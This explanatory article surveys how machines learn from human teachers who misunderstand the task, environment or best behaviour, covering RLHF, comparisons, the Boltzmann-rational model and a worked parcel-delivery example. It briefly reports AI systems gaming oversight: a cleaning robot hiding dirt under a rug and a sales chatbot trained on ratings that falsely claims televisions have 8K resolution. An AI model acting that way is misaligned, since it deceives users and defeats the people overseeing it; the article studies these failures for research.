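# Learning from human teachers who do not know the task, the environment or the best behaviour

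## What does a machine learn from a human teacher, and what is the teacher assumed to know?

Learning from human teachers is a branch of machine learning in which a robot, a game-playing program or a language model learns how to behave from people's demonstrations, instructions and feedback. Designers use it when nobody can write the goal as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Most people can recognise a good result in these tasks, but few could define it in terms of a robot's sensor readings.

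The teacher, or supervisor, is the person who guides the machine, which is called the learner. Every method in the field rests on an assumption about what the teacher knows. Teachers often know less than is assumed, and the consequences depend on how they teach.

### Policy, reward, return and value

A household robot might have to move four plates from the dinner table to the dishwasher. At each moment it is in some state (where it stands, what it holds, which plates remain) and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose. A reward is a number that scores a single step, such as 1 for each plate that reaches the dishwasher and −1 for each plate that breaks. The return is the total reward over the whole job.

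Suppose carrying all four plates at once breaks one on average, for an expected return of 3 − 1 = 2. Carrying three and then one breaks a plate every other evening, for an expected return of 3. Making two trips with two plates each breaks nothing and earns 4. These figures are the values of three possible first actions. An action's value is the expected return from taking it now and following the policy afterwards.

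A related quantity, the advantage, measures an action against the learner's present habits: it is the value of the action minus the return that the current policy would earn from the same state. For a robot that always grabs four plates, picking up two has an advantage of 4 − 2 = 2. (Formal treatments, such as the survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which makes no difference to the plates.)

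In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward and the machine finds a policy by trial and error. Without a written reward, the machine has to learn from the teacher which behaviour is good, usually through demonstrations, advice, corrections, ratings or comparisons.

### Demonstrations and advice

In a demonstration, the teacher does the task, by hand or by steering the robot, while the learner records the action taken in each state. The simplest way to use this record is behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to the state-action pairs. Zhang and colleagues describe a small quadrotor that learned to fly along forest trails this way. Its training images came from cameras mounted on a hiker, and each was labelled with the direction in which the hiker walked. A cloned policy copies whatever the demonstrator did, so its quality depends on the demonstrator's skill.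 Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep TAMER* that imitation typically limits the learner to the demonstrator's own level.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour would score best, and then finds its own policy for that reward. This requires more of the teacher than cloning does. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) explain in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that the learner treats the demonstration as a choice from everything the person could have done. They call this set of options risky, because nobody observes it and the learner may get it wrong. The demonstrator therefore has to know the task, foresee how the environment will respond, and be skilled enough to carry out the best plan. A guest who thinks the plates are unbreakable will carry all four at once. A learner that takes this for near-perfect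 behaviour will infer that saving a trip matters more than a broken plate, and may then risk breaking the wine glasses to save a trip.

Advice applies to more specific situations. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, define it as suggesting an action to take when a certain condition holds, such as putting some plates down if you have more than two in hand. A correction changes what the learner is doing at that moment, as when someone pushes a robot's arm away from the table edge. Jeon and colleagues have the learner compare the push with every other push the person might have given, and spread its effect smoothly over the rest of the movement.

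Both require a teacher who knows the better action in the current situation, though not one who could do the whole task. Knox and Stone note that a trainer can sometimes tell that things went well or badly but not why, and then has no useful advice to give. Learners are seldom designed to allow for this. In the formal scheme of Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, a designer can score an instruction as optimal or give it a lower score to reflect how much confidence it deserves.

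### Ratings

Zhang and colleagues explain the appeal of ratings by comparing the teacher to a sports coach, who can improve an athlete whom the coach could never match. The teacher watches and signals "good" or "bad", but it is hard to decide what such a signal measures.

In Knox and Stone's TAMER framework (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), the learner credits each button press to the steps just before it. In the later Deep TAMER, these are the steps from 0.2 to 4 seconds before the press. The learner uses these rated steps to fit a function that predicts the teacher's rating of any action in any state, and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. It does not add up future ratings the way an ordinary reinforcement learner adds up future rewards. This makes sense only if each rating already accounts for the action's long-term effects, and Knox and Stone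 assume that the teacher considers them. In the terms used above, the learner treats a rating as the value of an action under the policy that the teacher has in mind.

Knox and Stone's definition of the problem requires the teacher to understand the measure of success. The teacher also has to know the environment well enough to see what an action will lead to. Grabbing four plates, for example, looks efficient for the first few seconds. In their 2009 paper, Knox and Stone found that the learner explores well enough by always taking the top-rated action, but they added that it needs some other way of exploring if there are actions that the teacher has not thought of or cannot value.

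The teacher does not need to be good at the task. Warnell and colleagues had people spend 15 minutes training an agent to play the Atari game Bowling, and the agents often outscored their trainers. This is good evidence that people can judge a performance they could not match, though it comes from a single game in which anyone can see how many pins fall.

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues challenged the idea that a rating describes the action alone, by showing that people rated the same step differently depending on how the learner had behaved before. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal by the shortest route that kept off certain squares. The dog's moves were scripted so that it behaved badly, passably or well for two rounds, depending on the group, and then took the same passable route in the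 third round for every group. Workers rated each step from −50 to 50, with negative numbers for scolding and positive numbers for praise. The first step of the third round received an average rating of 9.8 when the dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 when it had behaved passably, and −10.8 when it had behaved well.

Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), therefore treats a rating as an advantage, which is how much better or worse an action is than the learner's current behaviour. Suppose picking up three plates is worth 3. If the robot always grabs four, which is worth 2, picking up three is an improvement of 1 and deserves praise. If it has learned to carry two, which is worth 4, picking up three is a loss of 1 and deserves a rebuke. For a TAMER learner, these would be conflicting labels for one action. COACH can account for both, but it also requires the teacher to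 know how the learner currently behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues concede that, strictly, the trainer would have to "peer inside" the learner, though in practice the trainer watches and guesses.

### Comparisons and the Boltzmann-rational model

Comparisons require the least of the teacher, who looks at two pieces of behaviour, or two answers from a language model, and says which is better. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people can only "recognize" the behaviour they want. Their teachers were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds to choose. Between half an hour and five hours of comparisons was enough to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on most of the tasks.

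To turn choices into a reward, the learner needs a theory of how people choose. The standard one is the Boltzmann-rational model, according to which a person usually picks the better option and errs more often the closer the two are in value. For two courses of behaviour A and B with returns R(A) and R(B),

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \text{sigmoid}\big(\beta \times (R(A) - R(B))\big), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

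The number β represents the teacher's reliability. Let A be the evening with two careful trips (return 4) and B the evening with one trip and one broken plate (return 2). With β = 1, the model predicts that the teacher prefers A with probability sigmoid(2), or about 88%. This probability falls to 73% with β = 0.5 and to 50% with β = 0, and it approaches 100% as β grows.

The formula also implies that nobody gets an easy case wrong, which is unrealistic. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, so in their model the chance of a wrong answer is 5% even when one clip is much better.

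Jeon and colleagues showed that the same model also covers other kinds of feedback. The probability of any choice is proportional to e raised to β times its reward, and only the set of options changes: two clips for a comparison, every possible course of behaviour for a demonstration, every possible push for a correction. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply the model to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops, and ask how far each narrows down the rewards that the teacher might have in mind. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrow them most, since each one implies that the behaviour shown is better than many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow them most, because they can establish an order among all courses of behaviour. The efficiency of demonstrations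 depends on the assumption about the teacher, however. If the teacher is mistaken, all the comparisons implied by a demonstration are suspect at once.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes a robot that wrongly assumes a person's demonstrations are rational and infers the reward poorly. A robot that estimates β, the person's rationality level, does better, partly because it can switch to asking for comparisons. The paper also argues that a fitted β approximates many known systematic biases. But for any positive β, the formula makes the better option the more likely choice. Lowering β makes the learner trust the teacher less, but it cannot represent a teacher who reliably prefers the worse option because of a false belief.

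Requiring a teacher only to recognise the better result also assumes more than it seems to. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, imagine two types of action, A and B. The teacher always sees that A is worth 1, but sees B as worth 10 in 40% of cases and mistakes it for worthless in the other 60%. B is worth at least 4 on average, even if the misjudged cases count as zero. But the teacher prefers A in most comparisons, so the learner concludes that A is better.

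### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the procedure that carries human judgements of this kind into large systems. By 2023, Casper and colleagues report, it had become the central method for finetuning leading language models. It has three steps:

1. People judge samples of the model's behaviour, most often by choosing the better of two answers.
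2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements. With comparisons, training adjusts its scores until the formula above fits the choices that people made.
3. Reinforcement learning changes the policy so that its behaviour scores highly on the reward model, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the original model.

Christiano and colleagues ran all three at once, so that people kept judging fresh behaviour, whereas developers of language models more often run them one after another. In either case, the reward model scores behaviour in the teacher's place almost all of the time. In the 2017 experiments, people judged less than 1% of the learner's interactions with its environment. This makes the method practical, but it also means that a teacher's misunderstanding can affect the scores of much behaviour the teacher never saw. Casper and colleagues stress that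 the reward model learns what people approve of, which may differ from what is good for them.

### The assumption of a knowledgeable teacher

Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi (2024), in *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments*, list as a gap in the literature that most papers assume the human knows the task, the environment and the goal, and may know the best behaviour as well. Real teachers, they note, may lack any of this knowledge and may give wrong feedback. They make the point in one paragraph and don't count papers, so it is only an informed impression. But it fits the reasons given in the original papers for using human teachers. Warnell and colleagues, for instance, explain that human trainers are useful because they typically understand the task well from the outset.

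*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced a related problem, scalable oversight, in which a designer knows the right objective, or at least has a way of evaluating it, but finds it impractical to do so often. For a robot that cleans an office, the proper test might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training run, so the robot has to learn from signs that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and it may learn to sweep the mess under the rug. Amodei and colleagues suggested combining a few thorough evaluations with many quick ones, and having the robot learn when the quick ones can be trusted.

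The term has since widened. Casper and colleagues still define scalable oversight in terms of limited resources and bandwidth, but they attribute its difficulty to human imperfection and to the prospect of overseeing systems more capable than people. They think mistakes caused by haste or inattention can be fixed within RLHF, but they class people's inability to judge difficult work as a fundamental limitation, because it can persist even with perfect information and extended time. In the 2016 version, a supervisor could establish whether the office was clean by inspecting it carefully for a few hours, and the difficulty was finding the time. A supervisor who knows less than the system may give the wrong answer however long they inspect its work.

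## What can a teacher fail to know, and how does each gap change the feedback?

Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel to a laboratory. It gains 20 points for the delivery and loses 1 point for each step. A long corridor takes 7 steps, so it is worth 20 − 7 = 13 points. A service lift takes 4 steps and is worth 16. A short corridor takes 3 steps, but there is ice at the far end, and the robot has an even chance of falling, which would lose it 30 points and end the delivery. It scores 17 if it stays upright and −33 if it falls, so the short corridor is worth −8 on average, and the lift is the best route.

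Someone teaching this robot could lack knowledge of:

- the task, meaning what counts as success (where the parcel should go)
- the environment, meaning what actions lead to (the short corridor makes robots fall)
- the situation, meaning what is the case at the moment or what the learner did (which way the robot went)
- the best behaviour, meaning which course of action has the highest value (taking the lift)

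The table shows how four teachers, each with one of these gaps, would value the three routes.

| Route to the laboratory | True value | Does not know about the ice | Does not know about the lift | Has the wrong destination in mind | Sees only whether the parcel arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | −8 | 17 | −8 | −18 | 10 |
| Long corridor | 13 | 13 | 13 | −7 | 20 |
| Service lift | 16 | 16 | not considered | −4 | 20 |

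### What each gap does to the feedback

The teacher who does not know about the ice recommends the short corridor, and would do so even with the lift in mind, since 17 is more than 16. With β = 0.5, the Boltzmann-rational model gives the probability that this teacher prefers the short corridor to the long one:

$$\text{sigmoid}\big(0.5 \times (17 - 13)\big) = \text{sigmoid}(2) \approx 88\%.$$

A learner that trusts the teacher infers from the 88% that the short corridor is worth 4 more than the long one, when it is actually worth 21 less. Under the same model, a teacher who knew about the ice would prefer the short corridor about once in 36,000 comparisons. Collecting more comparisons from the ignorant teacher only makes the learner more confident in its wrong estimate.

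A teacher can also know about the ice but underestimate its danger. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) sort human errors by the part of the decision they distort, such as the probabilities, the rewards or how far ahead the person looks. In their model of optimism, a person multiplies each outcome's probability by e raised to ω times the outcome's value, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With ω = 0.1, the teacher believes that an even chance of staying upright is a 99% chance, so the short corridor looks best again. Chan and colleagues studied simulated people, so they describe possible errors but don't show which ones real teachers make.

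A teacher who is wrong about the task might think the parcel is for the reception desk, 2 steps away. This teacher expects leaving it there to earn 18, but it actually earns −2. The teacher therefore rates the reception desk 22 points above the lift, when it is actually 18 points worse. The teacher still ranks the three routes to the laboratory correctly, because the ice and the distances don't depend on where the parcel belongs.

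A person's advice can be wrong about one part of a task and right about another. In *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Scherf, Turan and Koert had 28 people tell a robot arm how to sort blue and orange objects into boxes with matching coloured labels. The researchers did not tell them that the correct box actually depended on weight, which only the robot could sense. The participants gave wrong advice more often about which box to use than about going to an object and grasping it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes methods that look for such local failures, for instance by detecting which features of the task the teacher's demonstrations left unclear.

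The teacher who sees only whether the parcel arrived lacks information about the situation. To this teacher, the long corridor and the lift look equally good, and the short corridor looks 10 points worse than either because half of its parcels go missing. The teacher never sees the steps or the damage from a fall, so neither counts. If the robot happens to get across the ice, the teacher sees nothing wrong. Researchers call this partial observation and have a separate theory for it.

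A situation gap can also concern the current state of the world. If the ice forms only on cold nights, a teacher may know what it does to robots but not that it is there this morning. Looking at the floor would fix this gap, but it would not correct a teacher's belief that robots can walk on ice.

The teacher who does not know about the lift values every route they consider correctly, and merely has one route too few on the list. They recommend the long corridor, which costs the robot 3 points compared with the best route. Following the teacher who does not know about the ice costs 24. (Strictly speaking, not knowing that a lift exists is also a gap about the environment. A chess player who knows all the rules but cannot find the best move would be a purer case, though the advice falls short in the same way.)

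The loss stays at 3 only if the learner does not infer too much from the advice. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who notices only the more expensive of two packets of peanuts, because of its flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. The parcel robot could likewise infer that its teacher dislikes lifts, and then avoid them in buildings where the alternative is much worse than a long corridor.

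In one of Freedman and colleagues' simulations, the robot considered a route that avoided lava but did not end at the goal. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so demonstrated a long one that ran into lava. The robot assumed the person had rejected the lava-free route, and learned a badly wrong reward. In their randomly generated cases, the median loss was zero for every type of mistake about which options the person considered, but in the worst cases the robot learned the opposite of what it should have.

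### Ignorance, carelessness and different values

A teacher can know all of this and still give bad feedback. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) considers people who know what they want to show a robot but make mistakes while showing it, such as swinging at a puck and missing. Its method looks for a simple policy that the person might have been trying to demonstrate. This is sensible for a missed puck, but it wouldn't help in the ice example, because the teacher who recommends the short corridor is showing what they mean to show.

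Repeating a comparison helps to distinguish a careless teacher from one who lacks knowledge. If a careless teacher gets 5% of easy comparisons wrong, as in Christiano and colleagues' model, a majority vote over repeated answers removes the errors. The teacher who does not know about the ice will be wrong in about 88 of 100 comparisons between the two corridors, so a majority vote will pick the wrong corridor. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because mistakes can also be correlated across the people who judge a model's answers, as Casper and colleagues point out. For example, asking them to choose text that satisfies certain constraints can lead them to prefer evasive answers.

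Different values are harder to detect, because they can produce the same feedback as ignorance. Suppose another teacher knows about the lift but wants to keep it free for people in wheelchairs, and thinks this matters more than 3 points. They recommend the long corridor, just like the teacher who has never heard of the lift. Mentioning the lift will distinguish them, because only the teacher who didn't know about it will change their advice. The robot should take the lift despite that teacher's advice, but stay out of it if its teacher wants it kept free. Casper and colleagues list evaluators who pursue the wrong goals separately from those who find the work hard to judge. They also note that current techniques treat differences between evaluators as noise, which would hide the wheelchair users' interests as well as the mistakes.

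### Wrong, missing and uncertain feedback

A teacher who lacks knowledge may give a wrong answer, no answer or a doubtful one. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) distinguishes a teacher who gives erroneous information from one who gives no instruction in some situations and no feedback on some actions. In the parcel example, a little doubt is enough to improve the teacher's advice. If the teacher thinks the short corridor has ice with probability q, that route seems to be worth 17 − 25q. This is less than the long corridor's 13 when q is more than 0.16, so even a teacher who only vaguely suspects ice would recommend the long corridor.

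Silence is hard to interpret. He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, treat it as a third kind of feedback beside praise and criticism, and suggest that it could mean confusion or that the action was neither good nor bad. People can also stay silent on purpose. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people recordings of a cleaning robot and a robot arm at early, middle and late stages of learning, and asked how they would help. Some said they would hold back to let the robot become independent or to test what it had learned. The participants could not intervene, so these are only intentions, but they show that a learner can't assume a silent teacher is ignorant.

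Christiano and colleagues let their teachers say that two clips were equally good or that they could not compare them. The researchers recorded the first answer as an even split between the clips and left the second out of the data. This distinction is useful, but the teacher has to know which answer applies. The teacher who sees only whether the parcel arrived would honestly say that the long corridor and the lift are equally good. The learner would then have evidence that the two have the same value, though the lift is worth 3 more. Answering "unable to compare" would have done no harm, but a teacher will choose it only if they realise they are missing something.

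People sometimes reveal doubt through hesitation, but the sorting experiment suggests that a learner relying on this would miss mistakes people don't know they are making. When Scherf and colleagues gave people no feedback on the results, advice about which box to use came slightly faster than the other advice (a median of 1.60 seconds against 1.81), even though it was the part that went wrong. Once people could see after each round whether the sorting was correct, they became slower when choosing a box. In a further test, they knew that weight mattered and could see what the objects contained, such as feathers, stones or screws. They took a median of 2.56 seconds to choose a box for an unfamiliar object and 1.17 seconds for a familiar one. People therefore hesitated when they knew they might be wrong, which those who wrongly believed that colour was the rule had no reason to suspect.

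### Why judging can be easier than doing

The teacher who does not know about the lift would never suggest it. But if the robot tries the lift, this teacher can see that the trip takes 4 steps instead of 7, and prefer it. With β = 0.5, they would choose the lift over the long corridor in 82% of comparisons.

The classic demonstration is the backflip that Christiano and colleagues taught to Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, in 2017. Nobody had a formula for a good backflip, and a person cannot easily demonstrate one for a body so unlike their own. The researchers made 900 comparisons between clips themselves, in less than an hour, so the teachers knew exactly what they were looking for. The robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. *Preference Transformer* (2023) later reported double backflips learned from 300 human comparisons. A reward model that scored each moment separately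 failed because it could not count the rotations. The solution was a better reward model, and people still gave feedback by comparing clips.

Recognising a good setting can be easier than finding it, even when people are judging their own comfort. He et al. asked 40 students to find the lighting they liked best for reading, watching videos and talking. The students needed 7.85 steps per activity on average when they set the brightness directly, and 5.96 when the learner set it and they only reacted. When setting it themselves, they tended to overshoot, for example by going from too bright to very dark. Part of the gain comes from the learning algorithm, since with two other algorithms reacting took longer than setting the light directly.

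Judging does less for the teacher who does not know about the ice. They still think the short corridor is worth 17, so a clip of the lift will not change their mind, though a clip of the robot falling on the ice might. A judge with a fixed idea of the proper route can also mistake a better one for an error. *OSReward* (2026), which tests AI models as judges of software agents that operate computers, found that some judges mark a successful run as a failure because it reached the goal by an unexpected route. A human teacher who had never heard of the lift might likewise mark down a robot that turned away from both corridors.

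### When the result is delayed, hidden or lucky

A teacher who judges a clip before its consequences appear has to predict them, which requires much of the knowledge that judging was supposed to make unnecessary. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading for the wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, it escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. Judged only by what happens within the clips, the first is better because it contains no damage. A viewer will prefer the second only if they can predict the crash in the first. Similarly, the short corridor looks safe in a clip that ends just before the ice. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues' method failed to learn to beat the first level of the Atari game Qbert from human feedback, and they suggested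 that this may be because short clips of the game can be confusing and hard to evaluate.

With advice, the delay is often longer. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot helped customers choose products, and the customers rated it before finding out whether their purchase met their needs. During training, satisfaction rose while the real usefulness of the advice fell, eventually below zero. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot falsely claimed that two of the three models had it. When the raters saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before giving their rating, usefulness improved during training. A language model simulated the customers and raters in training, but the chatbot trained on outcomes also did better in a later study with human participants.

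Some consequences of an agent's behaviour never become visible to the teacher. Christiano and colleagues removed the standard penalty for large joint forces from their simulated robot tasks because a person watching a video cannot see those forces. This made the test fairer, but large forces would still wear out a real robot's motors. The judges in *OSReward* had a similar problem with software. They passed some failed runs because the error had left no trace on the final screens or in the agent's own account of its work.

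Luck can mislead even a teacher who sees everything that happened. In poker, the example He and colleagues use, the reward of an action varies from hand to hand. A bad action sometimes wins a lot of money, so a trainer is likely to praise it or be unsure how to respond. The trainer may also criticise a good action because it lost money.

In the parcel example, suppose the teacher judges each run by its result, again with β = 0.5. When the robot gets across the ice, the short corridor earns 17, and the teacher prefers it to the long corridor's 13 in 88% of comparisons. When the robot falls, the teacher almost never prefers the short corridor. Overall, the short corridor wins 44% of comparisons. A learner that treats these choices as judgements of the routes estimates that the short corridor is about half a point worse than the long one, when it is 21 points worse. If the chance of a fall were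 one in four, the short corridor would be worth 4.5, still far below 13, but it would win 66% of comparisons and the learner would rank it first. Rare disasters count for too little because a comparison records only which run was better, not by how much.

A teacher could avoid this by judging the decision instead of the result. Knox and colleagues propose a model in which people compare behaviour by its regret, which is the value of the best available action minus the value of the action taken, summed over the steps. Choosing the short corridor has a regret of 16 − (−8) = 24 whether or not the robot falls, choosing the long corridor has a regret of 3, and choosing the lift has a regret of 0. But the teacher has to know these values. A teacher who does not know about the ice would think the short corridor is the best action and has no regret. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model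 assumes people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is less true where people lack expertise. In their experiment, regret predicted people's choices better than the total reward in each clip did, but the task involved no chance, so the result cannot show how people deal with luck.

Psychologists have tested whether the outcome of a decision affects how people judge it. In a 1988 study described in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Baron and Hershey asked 20 people to evaluate medical decisions that were identical except for who made them and how they turned out. People gave higher ratings to the decisions that turned out well, even though they said that outcomes should not affect their judgement. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of over 2,000 people, found the same tendency. On a scale from −3 to 3, a physician's decision to go ahead with a heart operation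 received an average rating of 1.66 when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died, although the question stated the risk of death. Most people in both groups probably still thought the decision was right, so the outcome changed how highly they rated it but not whether they approved. Since people make this mistake even when they know the odds, telling a robot's teachers to ignore luck is unlikely to be enough.

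## How often are human teachers wrong?

To measure how often teachers are wrong, researchers need a standard to check the teachers' feedback against, called the ground truth. In robotics this is usually a reward that a programmer wrote, and in subjects such as physics it is usually an expert's answer. The error rate depends on the standard as well as on the teacher, because the standard can itself be mistaken or can measure something other than what the teacher was judging.

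### When people contradict the programmed reward

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, found a very high rate of disagreement between human judgements and a task's programmed reward. People compared short clips of a simulated robot hand turning a pen. Their comparisons contradicted the reward in 60% of cases when the clips showed the hand under human control, and in 55% of cases in a second set that also included clips of a program imitating the human operators. Yang and colleagues call this label noise.

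Noise alone would not raise the rate above 50%, because a teacher who tossed a coin would contradict the reward half the time. A true rate of 60% would mean that people tended to prefer something the reward counts against. But the samples are small. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), which used the same labels, reports 100 comparisons in each set, and 100 coin tosses produce 60 or more heads about once in 35 tries. The cautious reading is that people's choices were only weakly related to the reward, or unrelated to it.

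The labels come from the project behind *Preference Transformer*, whose researchers judged the clips for its published tasks themselves. If they also judged the pen clips, the labellers knew a lot about robotics. They may still have been unable to see what mattered, since it is hard to tell from a few seconds of video which of two pens came closer to its target angle. Many pairs must also have been closely matched, because the operators in the first set were all trying to do the task properly.

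People may also have judged by a different standard from the one used to calculate the reward, as happened in a maze task in *Preference Transformer*. Labellers were told to mark down a four-legged robot that had fallen over, even if it was nearer the goal. The paper also used a scripted teacher, a program that always picks the clip with more reward. In one pair of clips, the scripted teacher chose a robot that was nearer the goal but had flipped over, and the human chose the other robot. The human's choice counts as an error when measured against the reward, even though it followed the instructions.

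The labels can also be tested by training a learner on them. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* reports such tests on the two pen sets, using a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100. One standard algorithm scored 53.8 and 51.3 with the programmed reward, and 53.0 and 42.9 with a reward inferred from the human labels. A new algorithm that learned directly from the labels scored 76.3 and 75.1, which is surprisingly good given that the labels contradict the programmed reward more often than not.

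However, the learners also had recordings of the task. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, warn that when all the recordings show expert behaviour, algorithms of this kind largely ignore the reward and imitate the recordings. A good policy therefore doesn't prove that the labels were good. For the same reason, the labels may not have held the learners back much. Yang and colleagues say the labels limited their method's performance on the pens, yet it scored 89.0 on the set with 55% contradictions. The pen figures show how often people disagreed with a formula, but we can't tell from the evidence how much of that disagreement came from ignorance.

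Whether human or scripted teachers give better results can depend on the learner. *Preference Transformer* reports that, on simulated walking and hopping robots, a standard reward model led to an average score of 62 with human labels and 80 with scripted ones. With the paper's own reward model, the scores were 84 and 80. Testing only the standard model would have made people look like much worse teachers.

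### Easy questions for untrained people

Untrained people can do well when the question is simple and the answer is visible. In *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023) paid online workers to judge which of two situations was closer to a robot's goal. In the main task, the robot had to move through four connected rooms. Each worker also answered four control questions with known answers, and could pass with one wrong answer and one "I don't know". The researchers rejected 12 of the 78 workers, or 15%, for failing this check or leaving questions blank.

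The check excluded 12 of the 78 crowd workers. This is the share of workers who were unsuitable, not the share of answers that were wrong. It would probably be higher in an open crowd, because all 78 already had a qualification for reliable work. The robot learned as well from the remaining 66 workers as from 29 volunteers who were mostly experts in computer science and robotics. Expertise seems to add little when teachers are judging which of two points is nearer to a third.

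In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) found that a simulated kitchen robot learned better from human comparisons than from labels generated by a scripted reward. They collected 2,678 comparisons from 109 non-experts in 13 countries, who spent less than two minutes on a typical batch of 30. Torne and colleagues suggest that the people supplied information that their simple reward lacked. If they had used that reward as the ground truth, they would have counted some of this information as human error.

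The kitchen result doesn't give an error rate, because the method uses the comparisons only to decide where the robot explores, so it can tolerate many mistakes. But it makes the pen result harder to interpret, because people departed from a programmer's formula in both cases, and in the kitchen the robot did better as a result.

Crowds do less well when people have to decide for themselves what counts as good. Zhou and Biyik tested five ways of learning a reward from comparisons on 12 simulated tasks. The better methods predicted new comparisons well when they learned from simulated teachers, who mislabelled roughly 5% to 15% of comparisons, but none of the five did with labels from a real crowd. They think this is probably because the annotators had different preferences, in which case a label can be hard to predict without being wrong.

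### Questions that require expertise

Some questions have a definite answer that most people cannot find. GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists in those fields. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from outside the relevant field answered 34% correctly, despite having unrestricted web access and spending over 30 minutes per question on average. Experts who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised in retrospect.

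Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. If the non-experts knew some answers and guessed the rest, a score of 34% means they knew about 12% of them. The same calculation gives 53% for the experts. The questions were meant to be hard to answer with a web search, so these rates are weak evidence about everyday work. But they show that half an hour with a search engine cannot always replace training, and that even specialists get many hard questions in their own field wrong.

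Suppose a system answers these questions as accurately as the experts (65%), and a typical non-expert (34%) supervises it by rejecting every answer that differs from their own. The supervisor would then reject a correct answer on at least 65 − 34 = 31% of the questions. Training on this feedback would push the system towards the supervisor's mistakes.

Real supervision can be less crude than this. In GPQA, people had to produce an answer, but a teacher often only has to judge one. A non-expert who reads the system's answer and reasons may recognise that it is right. Separate experiments test whether people can check answers they could not have produced, and what help they need.

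### When the answer key is wrong

Checking ordinary teachers against experts does not remove all errors, because experts make mistakes too, as GPQA's scores show. So do the programmers who write tests for robots. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* reports an error in a widely used maze test for four-legged robots. The recordings that learners train on are meant for a goal that changes from run to run, but the test always used the same goal, so it measured success at an unintended task. When the researchers corrected the test, the score of one standard algorithm fell from 62 to 1.5 on one set of recordings.

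Mistakes in an answer key matter more as the learner improves. Suppose a key has wrong answers to 6% of the problems, and the learner solves those problems correctly. A learner that gets 30% of all the problems wrong would appear to get 36% wrong, and one in six of its apparent errors would be due to mistakes in the key. A learner that gets 2% wrong would appear to get 8% wrong, and three in four of its apparent errors would be due to mistakes in the key. Training the better learner to match the key would mostly teach it the experts' mistakes.

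People have a reason to look again when a model's answer differs from the answer key, but not when the model makes the same mistake as the expert who wrote the key, because its answer then counts as correct.

Selecting questions on which experts agree doesn't remove this problem. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions widely used to test AI models, contains only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts answered incorrectly. This filter sensibly removes ambiguous questions and careless errors in the answer key, but "correctly" means in agreement with the person who wrote the question. If the writer and both checkers had learned the same mistaken fact, the question would pass the filter, and non-experts who gave the true answer would be marked wrong, which would help it pass.

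### What makes errors more likely

The evidence is clearest for expertise, because GPQA gave experts and non-experts the same questions and the experts scored almost twice as high. In the four-room task, where anyone could see the answer, training on experts' labels brought no visible advantage. Lack of expertise therefore does the most harm when a question requires knowledge that people cannot get by looking.

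The effect of time is less certain. A hurried teacher will miss things a careful one would notice, but GPQA's non-experts had plenty of time and still did badly. Extra time helps when the teacher knows what to look for, as does the user in the office-cleaning example who inspects the room for a few hours.

Even experts make errors when some effects are hidden, such as joint forces that a video does not show. Hidden effects may also explain the errors on the pen clips, if the reward depended on small differences in angle.

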